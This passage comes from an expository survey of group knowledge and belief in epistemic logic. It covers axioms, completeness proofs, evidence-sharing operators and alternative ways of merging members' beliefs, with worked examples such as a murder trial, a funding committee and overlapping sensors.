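- Consistency of group belief with distributed knowledge: (K_1 φ_1 ∧ … ∧ K_n φ_n) → ¬B_A ¬(φ_1 ∧ … ∧ φ_n)

In the murder trial, the full group is Alice and Bob. Alice has the true evidence {w2, w4} and Ed's false alibi {w3, w4}. Bob has the true evidence {w1, w2} and the forged letters {w1, w3}. The actual world is w2, and Charles is innocent only in w3.

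Super-introspection means that the group knows what each member believes. To prove it, suppose member i believes φ at x. Her beliefs are the same throughout her cell, and the group's cell lies inside hers, so "i believes φ" is true throughout the group's cell. That cell is open and contains x, so it is a true justification.

The group also knows what its members do not believe. Dos Santos Gomes derives this from the other axioms. If a member i does not believe φ, she knows, and therefore believes, that she doesn't. By super-introspection, the group knows that she believes this. Her beliefs about her own beliefs are always correct, so the group can infer that she does not believe φ.

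Under Stalnaker's principles, believing φ is equivalent to knowing that one believes φ. Super-introspection is therefore Group Monotonicity restricted to statements about a member's own beliefs. Whatever she knows about them, the group knows too. This restricted law still holds because people have hard evidence of what they believe, which no new evidence can defeat.

In the trial, the pair knows that Alice and Bob each believe Charles is guilty, even though the pair does not believe it. Alice and Bob hold these beliefs before they share their evidence, and afterwards neither of them believes he is guilty. In the model, their agreement is not further evidence of guilt either. In all four worlds, including the one where Charles is innocent, each of them believes he is guilty, so their agreement does not rule out any of the worlds.

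Under weak monotonicity, a member's knowledge becomes group knowledge if the group believes the same thing, a condition the original principle lacks. If a member i knows φ, she has true evidence for it, so the group does too. A group knows whatever it both believes and has true evidence for, so if the group believes φ, it knows φ.

In the trial, the axiom does not apply to the verdict, because the pair does not believe that Charles is guilty. But suppose that Ed never testifies. The pair's strongest belief is then {w1, w2}, that Charles killed Daisy, so the pair believes that he is guilty. Since Alice knows that he is guilty, the pair knows it too. The same would be true if w4 were actual, although the pair's justification {w1, w2} would be false. Alice's evidence {w2, w4} would be true, but it conflicts with Bob's, which includes {w1}. The union of these two sets, {w1, w2, w4}, is both true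 and dense.

By the third axiom, if each member i knows φ_i, the group does not believe that at least one φ_i is false. Group Monotonicity would imply more, namely that the group knows that all the φ_i are true. To prove the axiom, suppose that each member i knows φ_i at x. Each has true evidence for her φ_i, and the intersection of all this evidence with the group's cell is an open set W that contains x. If the group believed that at least one φ_i was false, it would have a justification for this that overlapped W, which is impossible because all the φ_i are true throughout W.

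This explains why an error that Alice and Bob share in the trial disappears when their evidence is pooled. Each believes it is false that Charles both intended to kill Daisy and killed her. But Alice knows that he intended to kill her, and Bob knows that he killed her, so by the third axiom they cannot hold this belief as a group.

The axiom would fail if it referred to what members believe instead of what they know. Dos Santos Gomes describes two colleagues at a factory where the last person to leave must set the alarm. One hears a beep, takes it for the alarm and hurries out. The other later sees a light in the first one's office and leaves the alarm to him. Each is certain of not having set the alarm and believes that the other did. Their pooled hard evidence implies that nobody set it, so as a group they know that the alarm is not set, although both believe that it is.

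### How much a group can lose

The last two axioms together limit the harm that sharing evidence can do. Suppose a member knows φ. By the third axiom, the group does not believe ¬φ. (We can let every other member's φ_i be a trivial truth.) By weak monotonicity, if the group believes φ, it knows φ. So the group either knows φ or has no belief either way. Pooling all the evidence can leave a group in doubt about something that a member knew, as it does in the trial, but it cannot make the group believe the opposite.

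Dos Santos Gomes proves a sufficient condition for the group to know what a member knows. It is not among the axioms because stating it requires the language of evidence. If the group has no evidence, true or false, that i does not know φ, then the group believes φ. This is because the set of worlds where i knows φ is open, and if no evidence in the group's cell contradicts this set, it is a justification for φ. If i does know φ, then by weak monotonicity the group knows it too.

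The condition fails in the trial. In w2 and w4, but not in w1 and w3, Alice knows that Charles is guilty. Bob's forged letters are the evidence {w1, w3}, so they support exactly the proposition that Alice does not know that Charles is guilty.

### Proving that the evidence axioms are complete

As in the completeness proof for topological distributed knowledge, the aim is to find a model for every sentence that is consistent with the axioms. The proof replaces open sets with links between worlds. For each agent, world x has an evidence link to world y if all her evidence that is true at x is also true at y. She then has true evidence for φ at x exactly when φ is true in every world to which x links. This works for all finite models and for any others in which even infinite intersections of open sets are open. To find a group's evidence links, we intersect its members' links:

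| World | Alice's links lead to | Bob's links lead to | The pair's links lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | w1, w2, w3, w4 | w1 | w1 |
| w2 (actual) | w2, w4 | w1, w2 | w2 |
| w3 | w3, w4 | w1, w3 | w3 |
| w4 | w4 | w1, w2, w3, w4 | w4 |

A world is maximal if every world it links to also links back to it. In a finite model, an agent or group believes whatever is true in all the maximal worlds of the current cell. Alice's only maximal world is w4 and Bob's is w1, but all four worlds are maximal for the pair, so the pair has only trivial beliefs.

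Next, we build a model from sentences. Given a consistent sentence φ, we form a finite collection of its parts, their negations and a few related sentences. The worlds are the largest consistent sets of sentences from this collection, and the links between worlds depend on which evidence sentences those worlds contain. Logicians call this method filtration. If the collection has n sentences, the model has at most 2^n worlds, and φ is true in at least one of them.

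However, the result may be only a pseudo-model. In a pseudo-model, each group has its own links, which must be among the links of every smaller group inside it but need not include every link that all the members share. In the earlier example of the two coins, when we merged the four worlds into two, the pair lost its distributed knowledge that the coins match, because neither agent could tell the two worlds apart. If we give the pair its own links, from each world only to itself, the pair knows that the coins match again. This is a pseudo-model but not a genuine model, because both agents have links between the two worlds and the pair does not.

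Unravelling turns a pseudo-model into a genuine model. As in Fernández González's proof, the new worlds are paths through the old ones, with a label on each step. Here the label is the group whose link the step follows. In the coin example, agents a and b can each step to the world where the coins differ, and these two steps now lead to separate paths. This makes up for the merging, since the original model also had a separate world of this kind for each agent. A group's links are now exactly the intersection of its members' links. Each path satisfies the same sentences as the world at its end, so φ is still true at some path. The last step is to turn the links back into open sets.

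Decidability follows from the filtration step. A sentence is true somewhere in a genuine model if and only if it is true somewhere in a pseudo-model with at most 2^n worlds. Apart from copies that differ only in the names of the worlds, there are finitely many of these, so all of them can in principle be checked. Their number grows too fast for this to be a practical method. Dos Santos Gomes wrote programs for the easier task of checking whether a sentence is true in a given model.

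### From knowledge back to evidence

The proof for the language of knowledge and belief needs another step. It again builds a pseudo-model from sets of sentences, but this one, called the canonical model, uses all the sentences of the language and is therefore infinite. It has links for knowledge and belief but none for evidence, so we cannot unravel it in the same way. We first have to find evidence that would produce exactly this knowledge and belief.

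The opposite direction is easy. Given evidence links, belief links lead to the maximal worlds in the same cell, and a knowledge link is either an evidence link or a belief link. But different evidence can produce the same knowledge, so to go back we have to make a choice. Baltag and colleagues' representation theorem shows that the following choice works:

- Two worlds are in the same cell, for an agent or for the group, if knowledge links lead from both of them to some common world.
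- Each individual's evidence links are the same as her knowledge links.
- The group's evidence links are those of its knowledge links that are also knowledge links for every member. From a world that is maximal for the group, we keep only the link to itself.

The restriction on maximal worlds ensures that they remain maximal. Without it, the group might keep a link from one maximal world to another but lose the link back, which would change its beliefs.

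The theorem also shows why the three axioms are needed. Each corresponds to a condition on the links, and the construction uses all three:

| Axiom | Condition in the canonical model | What it ensures |
|---|---|---|
| Super-introspection | If the group has a knowledge link between two worlds, each member has the same belief links from both. | The group's cells lie inside each member's cells. |
| Weak monotonicity | Each of the group's knowledge links is a belief link for the group or a knowledge link for every member. | We can recover all the group's knowledge links from the evidence links. |
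| Consistency with distributed knowledge | From every world, the group has a belief link to some world to which every member has a knowledge link. | Every world has an evidence link to a maximal world, so the group's beliefs stay the same. |

The result is a pseudo-model for evidence that satisfies the same sentences about knowledge and belief. Unravelling it as before completes the proof. We can prove decidability without the representation theorem by translating any sentence about knowledge and belief into the language of evidence, using the two definitions given earlier, and applying the decision procedure for that language.

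### Reasoning about evidence-sharing

We can extend the evidence language with an operator [share_I], so that [share_I] φ means that φ is true after the members of I share all their evidence. The reduction axioms for atoms, "not" and "and" are the same as for resolution. Those for soft evidence have the same form as the ones for distributed knowledge:

- [share_I] □_J φ ↔ □_{J∪I} [share_I] φ, if I and J have a member in common
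- [share_I] □_J φ ↔ □_J [share_I] φ, if they do not

Both also hold with [∀] in place of □.

The story of the missing cake illustrates overlapping groups. Bob and Charles, as a group, believe that Charles ate the cake. Bob then goes to see Alice, who confesses, and the two of them share all their evidence. Because Bob belongs to both groups, he and Charles together now have the same hard evidence that all three roommates together had before. As a group, Bob and Charles therefore know that Alice ate the cake, although Charles has heard nothing new.

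In the language of knowledge and belief, the axioms for sharing within the full group are even simpler. They hold whether α is an individual or the full group:

- [share_A] K_α φ ↔ K_A [share_A] φ
- [share_A] B_α φ ↔ B_A [share_A] φ

Let g be the statement that Charles the lawyer is guilty of a crime, and let a and b be Alice and Bob in the murder trial. Will Alice know, after they share their evidence, that Bob does not believe g? We can eliminate the sharing operator one step at a time:

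1. [share_A] K_a ¬B_b g
2. K_A [share_A] ¬B_b g, by the axiom for knowledge
3. K_A ¬[share_A] B_b g, by the axiom for negation
4. K_A ¬B_A [share_A] g, by the axiom for belief
5. K_A ¬B_A g, by the axiom for atoms

Sharing no longer appears in the last line. By Stalnaker's principles, the line is equivalent to ¬B_A g, since a group that does not believe something knows that it does not believe it. The pair does not believe that Charles is guilty, so the answer is yes.

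As with resolution, the same method works for every sentence, so every sentence about sharing is provably equivalent to one without it. The operator therefore adds no expressive power. Completeness and decidability also carry over from the original language, because we can replace any sentence with its equivalent in that language.

This depends on having group operators in the language. If the language had operators only for individual knowledge, adding sharing would increase its expressive power. In the model with four worlds for the two coins, if the agents pooled their information, both would learn that the coins match. In the merged model with two worlds they would not, although no sentence about individual knowledge distinguishes the two models. For the same reason, Baltag and colleagues extend the language of knowledge and belief only with sharing among all the agents. If two of three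 agents share their evidence, each then knows what the two knew as a group, and this language has no operator for that group.

### The open problem of smaller groups

It would be natural to add K_I and B_I for every group I. The three axioms remain true if we replace the individual with any group J and the full group with any group I that contains J:

- B_J φ → K_I B_J φ
- (K_J φ ∧ B_I φ) → K_I φ
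- If each group J inside I knows some φ_J, then I does not believe that these statements are not all true.

In the thesis, dos Santos Gomes conjectured that these axioms, together with Stalnaker's principles for every group, are complete. But Baltag and colleagues wrote in their August 2025 paper that completeness was "not at all clear", and listed finding a complete system as an open question.

They could not see how to extend the representation theorem to smaller groups. The construction used for the full group will not work for them. From a world that is maximal for the full group, that construction keeps only the world's link to itself. If we did the same for the group {a, b} when there is a third agent, c, the world would also become maximal for {a, b, c}, because the evidence links of all three have to be among those of {a, b}. But a world can be maximal for {a, b} without being maximal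 for the larger group, because c's evidence may favour another world that a and b cannot separate from it. The construction could therefore change what the larger group believes. This problem cannot arise for the full group, because there is no larger group.

The logic is nevertheless decidable, because we can translate any sentence about the knowledge and beliefs of groups into the evidence language, which has operators for every group and a decidable logic. A complete system therefore exists trivially, since we could take every valid sentence as an axiom and use the decision procedure to recognise the axioms. But such a list would not explain how the knowledge of different groups is related, and finding a short list of principles that does is an open problem.

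### The proof theory of ordinary distributed knowledge

The theory of ordinary distributed knowledge is much more developed. Logicians have had complete systems for all groups since 1992, and recent work examines the structure of proofs. Murai, Liu and Sano (2026), in *Analytic Cut in Epistemic Logics with Distributed Knowledge*, studied S5 and two weaker logics, K45 and KD45. In both weaker logics, agents are fully introspective but can believe falsehoods. In KD45, each agent's beliefs are also consistent.

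Murai and colleagues note that an early set of axioms for KD45 wrongly treated a group's distributed beliefs as always consistent too. A later version corrected this. Virtual group belief, by contrast, is consistent for every group.

Murai and colleagues use sequent calculi, which are systems for deriving statements of the form "if all of these sentences are true, then at least one of those is". One rule, called cut, lets us use a lemma in a proof. If we can derive φ, and can derive a conclusion from φ, then we can derive the conclusion. Cut makes it hard to search for proofs because φ could be any sentence. Some logics don't need cut, including K45 and KD45 for a single agent, but Murai and colleagues show that these two do need it when we add distributed knowledge. S5 needs it even without distributed knowledge.

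They prove that a restricted version of the rule, analytic cut, is enough in all three logics. In analytic cut, the lemma must be part of a sentence in the conclusion, so there are only finitely many candidates. Their proof uses pseudo-models, as the completeness proofs for group evidence do.

Their rules depend on Group Monotonicity. Roughly, if what some groups know implies χ, then any group that contains all of them has distributed knowledge of χ. If we applied this rule to virtual group knowledge, we could infer from the fact that K_i φ implies φ that K_i φ also implies K_A φ, which is false in the murder trial. A sequent calculus for virtual group knowledge would therefore need different rules.

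Analytic cut also gives a new proof of Craig interpolation for these logics. This property means that if one sentence implies another, the first implies an intermediate sentence that in turn implies the second. The intermediate sentence mentions only atomic facts and agents that occur in both of the others. An earlier proof used models, whereas Murai and colleagues obtain the intermediate sentence from a derivation.

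Uniform interpolation is a stronger property, which Wang and Fang proved for six logics with D. It means that every sentence has a strongest consequence that leaves out a given atomic fact. One use is hiding information.

Suppose Anne knows p and Bill knows that if p then q. If we remove p from this description, the result is that they have distributed knowledge of q. This is the strongest statement without p that follows from the description. In any S5 model where they have distributed knowledge of q, we can change the truth value of p so that p is true in exactly the worlds Anne leaves open. Anne then knows p. Bill knows that if p then q, because any world he leaves open where p is true is also one that Anne leaves open, so q is true there. The change doesn't affect sentences that do not mention p, so any such sentence that follows from the original description must already have been true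 in the model.

In general, the result may be more complicated than the original sentence. For K45, KD45 and S5, Wang and Fang show that if the original has knowledge operators nested k + 1 deep, the result needs a depth of at most 2k + 1. In Anne and Bill's case, k is 0, so both depths are 1.

S4 is not among the six logics. Even for a single agent, it has Craig interpolation but not uniform interpolation. The soft evidence of individuals and groups satisfies S4, so the logic of group evidence may also lack uniform interpolation.

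## Other ways to combine members' information

Some logicians combine members' beliefs without first examining the evidence for them. The simplest way is to intersect the sets of worlds the members' beliefs leave open, as in the definition of distributed knowledge. In the murder trial, Alice's beliefs leave open only w4 (intent without killing) and Bob's leave open only w1 (killing without intent). The intersection is empty, so the pair has distributed belief in every statement, including both that Charles is guilty and that he is innocent.

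Alice and Bob each have consistent beliefs, but people with consistent beliefs can become inconsistent by sharing them, as Velázquez-Quesada (2024) points out in *On distributed beliefs*. Consistent databases can also become inconsistent when they are combined. *A Modal Logic Framework for Multi-agent Belief Fusion* assumes that each agent's beliefs are consistent but allows collective beliefs to be inconsistent.

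Virtual group belief stays consistent by using only justifications. Other methods take different information from the members or combine it by different rules. They also differ in whether the group can lose something a member believed or knew.

### Merging weighted belief bases

Lorini and Rozplokhas (2025) start from belief bases, which are lists of the sentences that agents explicitly believe. If we simply put all the members' sentences on one list, a single conflict makes everything follow from it. Lorini and Rozplokhas therefore give each sentence a weight, which represents how strongly the agent believes it. They combine the lists in three steps:

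1. The group's weight for a sentence is the sum of its members' weights.
2. The implausibility of a state is the total weight of the group's sentences that are false in that state.
3. The group believes φ with strength at least k if φ is true in every state whose implausibility is at most k.

The strength of a belief therefore measures how much information the group could remove from its list and still reach the same conclusion.

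In their example, a committee of four must decide whether a research project is fundable. All four believe that the project is fundable if and only if its idea is innovative and its consortium is strong. Ann believes that the idea is innovative, and Cath believes that it is not. Bob believes that the consortium is strong, and John believes that it is not.

Suppose each member gives the rule a weight of 3, and that the weights for the other beliefs are 4 for Ann, 2 for Bob, 1 for Cath and 3 for John. The last three columns show how implausible each state is:

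| Innovative idea | Strong consortium | Fundable | Ann and Bob | Cath and John | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| yes | no | no | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| no | yes | no | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| no | no | no | 6 | 0 | 6 |

(States that break the rule have an implausibility of at least 6 for each pair and 15 for the whole committee.)

Ann and Bob believe with strength 1 that the project is fundable, because the least implausible state in which it is not fundable has a value of 2. Cath and John believe with strength 3 that it is not fundable. Their belief is stronger because each has a sufficient reason for it, and both reasons would have to be wrong for the belief to be false.

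For the whole committee, every state has an implausibility of at least 3, so the committee believes everything at strengths 0, 1 and 2. Lorini and Rozplokhas use this threshold to measure disagreement, which gives the committee a disagreement of strength 3. At strength 3, only the state in the second row remains, and the committee consistently believes that the idea is innovative, the consortium is weak and the project is not fundable.

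Adding members can make a state more implausible but never less. So a group believes whatever any member believes, at least as strongly as that member does, and Group Monotonicity holds. But for beliefs below the threshold, this holds only because the group believes everything. If we count only beliefs at or above the threshold, the committee keeps Cath and John's conclusion but loses Ann and Bob's.

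The same method applies to the evidence in the murder trial. Each of the four worlds contradicts two of the four items. If all the items have the same weight, the worlds are equally implausible and the pair has only trivial beliefs, as with virtual group belief. But suppose the love letters have a weight of 1, because they look fabricated, and the other items have a weight of 3. Then w2 and w4 have an implausibility of 4, while w1 and w3 have 6. At strength 4, the pair believes that Charles intended to kill Daisy, and therefore that he is guilty.

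Weighting members' information answers the objection that a rumour should not count as much as a careful calculation, but the method includes no rule for choosing the weights. Adding the weights also assumes that members are independent, so a rumour that two members heard from the same person would count twice.

### Cautious and bold distributed belief

Lindqvist, Velázquez-Quesada and Ågotnes (2022), in *Cautious Distributed Belief*, resolve conflicts without weights. A subgroup is consistent if there is at least one world that all its members' beliefs leave open, and maximally consistent if adding anyone else from the group would make it inconsistent. The group has cautious distributed belief in φ if every maximally consistent subgroup has distributed belief in φ.

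In the murder trial, Alice and Bob each form a maximally consistent subgroup of one. Together they consider w1 and w4 possible, so they believe that Charles is guilty. Unlike with virtual group belief, the group always believes whatever all its members believe, because every maximally consistent subgroup contains at least one member.

The results differ because members can contribute either their evidence or only their final beliefs. Van Benthem and Pacuit applied a similar rule to pieces of evidence instead of people. Under their rule, Alice and Bob's four items leave all four worlds open, because the alibi and the letters can combine to support Charles's innocence. When only final beliefs count, these two items are never combined. Alice and Bob keep the correct verdict only because they miss this conflict, as they did when they shared only their verdicts.

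A group can still lose what only some of its members believe. In an example with three agents, a believes that p is true and q is false, b believes q but is unsure about p, and c believes p but is unsure about q:

| World | p | q | a leaves open | b leaves open | c leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (actual) | true | true | 2 | 1, 3 | 1, 4 |
| 2 | true | false | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | false | true | 3 | 1, 3 | 3 |
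| 4 | true | false | 4 | 4 | 1, 4 |

In world 1, a and b leave open different worlds, with no overlap, so the pair leaves open every world that either of them does, namely worlds 1, 2 and 3. The pair believes neither p nor q, although a believes p and b believes q. When c joins, b and c can combine their information, which leaves open only world 1. a can combine information with neither of them, and still leaves open only world 2. The group of three therefore believes p but not q.

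Members a and c do not contradict each other about p or q, but they cannot combine their beliefs because they disagree about what c believes. In world 2, c believes that q is false, so a wrongly thinks that c believes this. In fact, c is unsure about q and is aware of being unsure. A disagreement on any subject can therefore prevent two members from combining their beliefs. Weighted belief bases are less drastic, because they let a group give up one sentence without setting aside a member's other beliefs.

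Cautious distributed belief is inconsistent only if every member's own beliefs are inconsistent. However, it need not be introspective, even when all the members are. Suppose there are three worlds and p is false only in world 3:

| World | a leaves open | b leaves open | The pair leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1, 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2, 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

In world 1 the pair believes p, but in world 2 it does not. Since the pair considers world 2 possible in world 1, it believes p there without believing that it does. Standard distributed belief, by contrast, inherits introspection from the members but not consistency.

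Standard and cautious distributed belief coincide whenever the whole group is consistent, because its only maximally consistent subgroup is then the group itself. Because they coincide in this case, we can define standard distributed belief in φ as "the group is inconsistent or has cautious distributed belief in φ", provided that the language has a symbol for "the group is inconsistent". Without that symbol, a language with only cautious distributed belief is less expressive than one with standard distributed belief. With knowledge, the two notions always coincide, since nobody rules out the actual world and the group is therefore consistent.

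*Variations on distributed belief* (Lindqvist, Velázquez-Quesada and Ågotnes, 2024) adds a bold version, which requires at least one maximally consistent subgroup to have distributed belief in φ. In the first example, a and b have bold distributed belief in q and also in ¬q. They do not have bold distributed belief in the conjunction q ∧ ¬q, because no consistent subgroup has distributed belief in a contradiction.

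Bold distributed belief satisfies Group Monotonicity if each member's beliefs are consistent, because any consistent subgroup is part of a maximally consistent one, which believes everything the smaller subgroup does. But a group that believes two statements may not believe their conjunction, so we cannot treat the group as one person reasoning from all its beliefs.

### Pooling observations

Members sometimes disagree because the world has changed since they last looked. Hu, Miller and Lipovetzky (2024), in *Where Common Knowledge Cannot Be Formed, Common Belief Can*, study such cases in automated planning, where a computer searches for a sequence of actions that achieves a goal. In their model, an agent knows what she can see now and believes that everything else is as she last saw it, unless she has evidence that it has changed.

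To find a group's distributed belief, they pool the members' observations at each moment and then apply the same rule. For each variable, the group uses the most recent value that any member saw. In one of their examples, x and y change twice:

| Time | Actual values | Who sees what | The group's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | x = 1, y = 2 | a sees both | x = 1, y = 2 |
| 1 | x = 3, y = 4 | b sees y | x = 1, y = 4 |
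| 2 | x = 5, y = 6 | c sees x | x = 5, y = 4 |

At time 2, a still believes that x = 1 and y = 2, but the group believes neither. So the group may not believe everything a member believes, but it does keep whatever a member knows by seeing it now, because no observation is more recent.

The group can even believe the opposite of what all its members believe. Suppose that a sees that y = 10, then b sees that x = 1 and y = 2, and then a sees that x = 9. Both agents believe that x is smaller than y, because a thinks that the values are 9 and 10, and b thinks that they are 1 and 2. But the most recent sightings are x = 9 and y = 2, so the group believes that x is larger.

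The group's beliefs are always consistent and fully introspective, because the group reasons like a single agent who sees whatever any member sees. This works because the observations are never false. If two observations differ, the value must have changed in between, so it makes sense to trust the later one. The rule would not help with Ed's lie or the forged letters.

Hu and colleagues built a planner that uses this method and tested it on 17 problems from two settings. In one setting, a box contains the number 2. Two agents can look inside, but not at the same time, and a hidden agent can add to the number or subtract from it. In about 0.01 seconds, the planner found a two-step plan to give the pair distributed belief that the number is less than 2. The hidden agent subtracts 1, and one of the pair looks. A plan to give both agents this belief needed four steps, because each had to look.

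A four-step plan also produced common belief that the number was less than 2, which explains the paper's title. The agents never see the number together, so they cannot have common knowledge of it. But each sees the other look, and neither has any reason to think the number has changed.

In the other setting, four agents move between two rooms and can share secrets or lie about them. One goal was for the group to have distributed belief that everyone believes agent a's secret, while agent a does not believe that everyone does. The planner solved this in 3.3 seconds. The slowest problem, which took 152 seconds, was to make everyone believe that everyone believes the secret, without this becoming common belief.

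The planner used a simple breadth-first search, and Hu and colleagues knew of no other planner that could handle distributed or common belief. The results therefore show that the method works on small problems, but not how it compares with alternatives.

### Repeated communication without full introspection

In the earlier example, Carol used what Bob did not know to infer which world they were in. Crescenzi develops a general theory of groups whose members may lack full introspection. Everything the members know is true, so they have no conflicts to resolve, but what the group can learn depends on how they reason about what they hear.

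Members tell one another everything they know, including what they would know in other possible worlds. They then revise their knowledge and may share the results again. The theory allows for three kinds of inference:

- Combining facts: a member who knows several facts also knows whatever they imply together.
- Positive introspection: if a member knows A only in certain worlds, then whenever she knows A, she can infer that she is in one of those worlds.
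- Full introspection: she can also learn from not knowing A, because she must then be in one of the other worlds.

All members combine facts, but some use neither kind of introspection. None of these inferences removes knowledge, so the group keeps everything each member knew at the start.

The order in which members reason can matter as well. Suppose there are three worlds, which Carol cannot tell apart, and that Bob and a third person, Dan, have the following information:

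| World | Bob leaves open | Dan leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 3 |

If Carol hears only from Bob, she can recognise world 1, because it is the only world where Bob knows that they are not in world 3. If she hears from Dan at the same time and merges the two reports before reflecting on them, she can no longer tell world 1 from world 2. In both worlds, at least one of the men knows that they are not in world 3, and Carol has not kept track of which one. She would have avoided this problem by considering Bob's report separately.

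If Dan also merges the reports first, the three of them cannot recognise world 1, although Bob and Carol could as a pair. A larger group can therefore know less than one of its subgroups, though it still knows everything each member knew.

Crescenzi calls each possible way of revising one's knowledge a revision type. Because order matters, there are seven types instead of one for each of the three levels of introspection. One type is higher than another if it can reproduce all of the other's inferences, but some pairs cannot be ranked.

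Crescenzi proves that the members of any group have one or two highest types between them. If there is only one, any member of that type can act as the wise man. The others tell her what they know, and she works out everything the group has distributed knowledge of.

If there are two highest types, no member can reproduce everyone else's inferences, so two people, one of each type, share the wise man's role. All the members first report to these two, who also report to each other. The two revise their knowledge and then share their new conclusions. The more introspective of them ends up with the group's distributed knowledge, which can exceed what any member could have inferred from everyone's initial reports.

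### Members who learn only what bears on their questions

Even a careful reasoner may ignore information that seems irrelevant. Baltag, Boddy and Smets (2018), in *Group Knowledge in Interrogative Epistemology*, use the history of continental drift as an example. Geographers had noticed for centuries that the coasts on either side of the Atlantic fit together, but most scientists regarded this as a coincidence because it did not answer any question they were asking.

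In their model, each agent has a set of questions, which divides the worlds into cells. All her questions have the same answers in every world of a cell, and she cannot know anything that is true in some of those worlds but false in others. When she hears a piece of information, she learns only its strongest consequence that bears on her questions.

If all the members share everything they know, each still considers possible every world in which her questions have the same answers as in some world compatible with all the members' information. The group's "epistemic potential" is what becomes common knowledge after this exchange. It includes everything that was already common knowledge about the facts, and nothing that was not already distributed knowledge.

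Baltag, Boddy and Smets apply this to a hiring committee. Alan is a philosopher and Betty is a logician, and they have two candidates:

| Candidate | References | Philosophy | Logic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Mary | 6 | 8 | 10 | 24 |

Alan knows Mary and John's scores for references and philosophy, and Betty knows their scores for references and logic. Together, they have distributed knowledge that Mary's total is higher than John's. But if Alan thinks logic is irrelevant to the job and Betty thinks philosophy is irrelevant, neither learns anything from the other. The reference scores are the only ones they both consider, so John may get the job.

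Alan also knows that John's philosophy score is higher than Mary's, but this cannot become common knowledge, because Betty does not take it in. So even true information that a member keeps may never become group knowledge in this sense. Group Monotonicity fails here because the members have different interests, whereas in the murder trial it failed because of misleading evidence.

The committee could solve its problem without every member taking an interest in every subject. If Alan and Betty both also wanted to know which candidate had the higher total, they would learn the answer from the exchange and it would become common knowledge, but Alan would not have to learn either candidate's logic score. Committees often rely on experts in this way, so the result depends as much on which questions the members ask as on what they understand.

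Learning selectively can also undermine introspection. Suppose there are four worlds and agent a has no information about them, but her questions separate all of them except 1 and 2. Agent b can tell whether the actual world is in {1, 3} or {2, 4}. If they share their information in world 1, a leaves open worlds 1, 2 and 3, so she knows that world 4 is not actual. In world 2, however, she would leave open worlds 1, 2 and 4, so she would not know this. Since she cannot rule out world 2 when she is in world 1, she does not know that she knows that world 4 is not actual.

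We could count only introspective knowledge by also leaving open every world that a chain of a's links can reach. All four worlds would then be open again, and a would have learned nothing. This choice doesn't affect the group's potential, because the definition of common knowledge already includes such chains.

### Groups that can distinguish more than their members

A group may also be able to distinguish worlds that none of its members can. Goubault, Kniazev and colleagues (2023), in *Semi-simplicial Set Models for Distributed Knowledge*, give an example with three sensors whose ranges overlap. Each sensor can only count the targets within its own range, and each of them detects one. There are five possibilities:

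| World | Number of targets | Sensors that detect the same target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1, 2 and 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 and 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 and 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 and 2 |
| 5 | 3 | none |

Each sensor's information is consistent with all five worlds, so the intersection of the sensors' sets of possible worlds also contains all five. By the standard definition, the sensors therefore have no distributed knowledge of how many targets there are. But suppose sensors working together can determine whether they have detected the same target. Sensors 1 and 2 can then distinguish world 1 from world 2, and all three together can identify the actual world.

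To represent this, Goubault and colleagues give each group its own relation between worlds instead of calculating it from the members' relations. They require only that if a group cannot distinguish two worlds, none of its subgroups can either. Group Monotonicity therefore holds, but the group's knowledge need not follow from what its members know. The pseudo-models in the completeness proofs also have separate relations for groups, but as a technical step rather than as a description of the situation itself.

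These models get their name from a geometric way of drawing them. Each point represents one agent's view of the situation, and each world connects one point per agent, so with three agents each world is a triangle. In an example from Goubault and colleagues, agents a, b and c each receive one of four cards. If a holds card 1 in one deal and card 4 in another, while b holds card 2 and c holds card 3 in both, the two triangles share b's point, c's point and the edge between them. This means that b and c cannot distinguish the deals even together.

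In a simplicial complex, two triangles that share two points must also share the edge between them. A semi-simplicial set allows two separate edges between the same points. Neither b nor c alone can then distinguish the two worlds, but together they can.

*Synergistic Knowledge* (Cachin, Lehnherr and Studer, 2024) uses similar models for computer processes that share a resource. In one example, two processes each add a value to a queue. Each knows that the queue contains its own value, but neither knows which value came first. Together they can tell which came first.

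Cachin and colleagues specify which agents cooperate. They write {{P}, {Q}} for the ordinary combination of what P knows with what Q knows, and {{P, Q}} for what P and Q can establish together. In the sensor example, {{1, 2}, {1, 3}, {2, 3}} is enough to identify the world, because no two worlds match in which pairs of sensors have detected the same target.

One could object that the extra information comes from the queue, not from P and Q. We could then treat the queue as a third agent and apply the standard definition to all three. Cachin and colleagues acknowledge that one could add agents to represent such relationships, but their notation makes this unnecessary.

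Goubault and colleagues also prove that every semi-simplicial model is bisimilar to a model based on an ordinary simplicial complex, in which a group's knowledge does come from intersecting its members' information. The same sentences about distributed knowledge are true in both models, so they can't be used to tell whether the sensors know the number of targets by cooperating or by combining information each already has. For the sensors, however, the ordinary model is an infinite tree, while the semi-simplicial one needs only five worlds.
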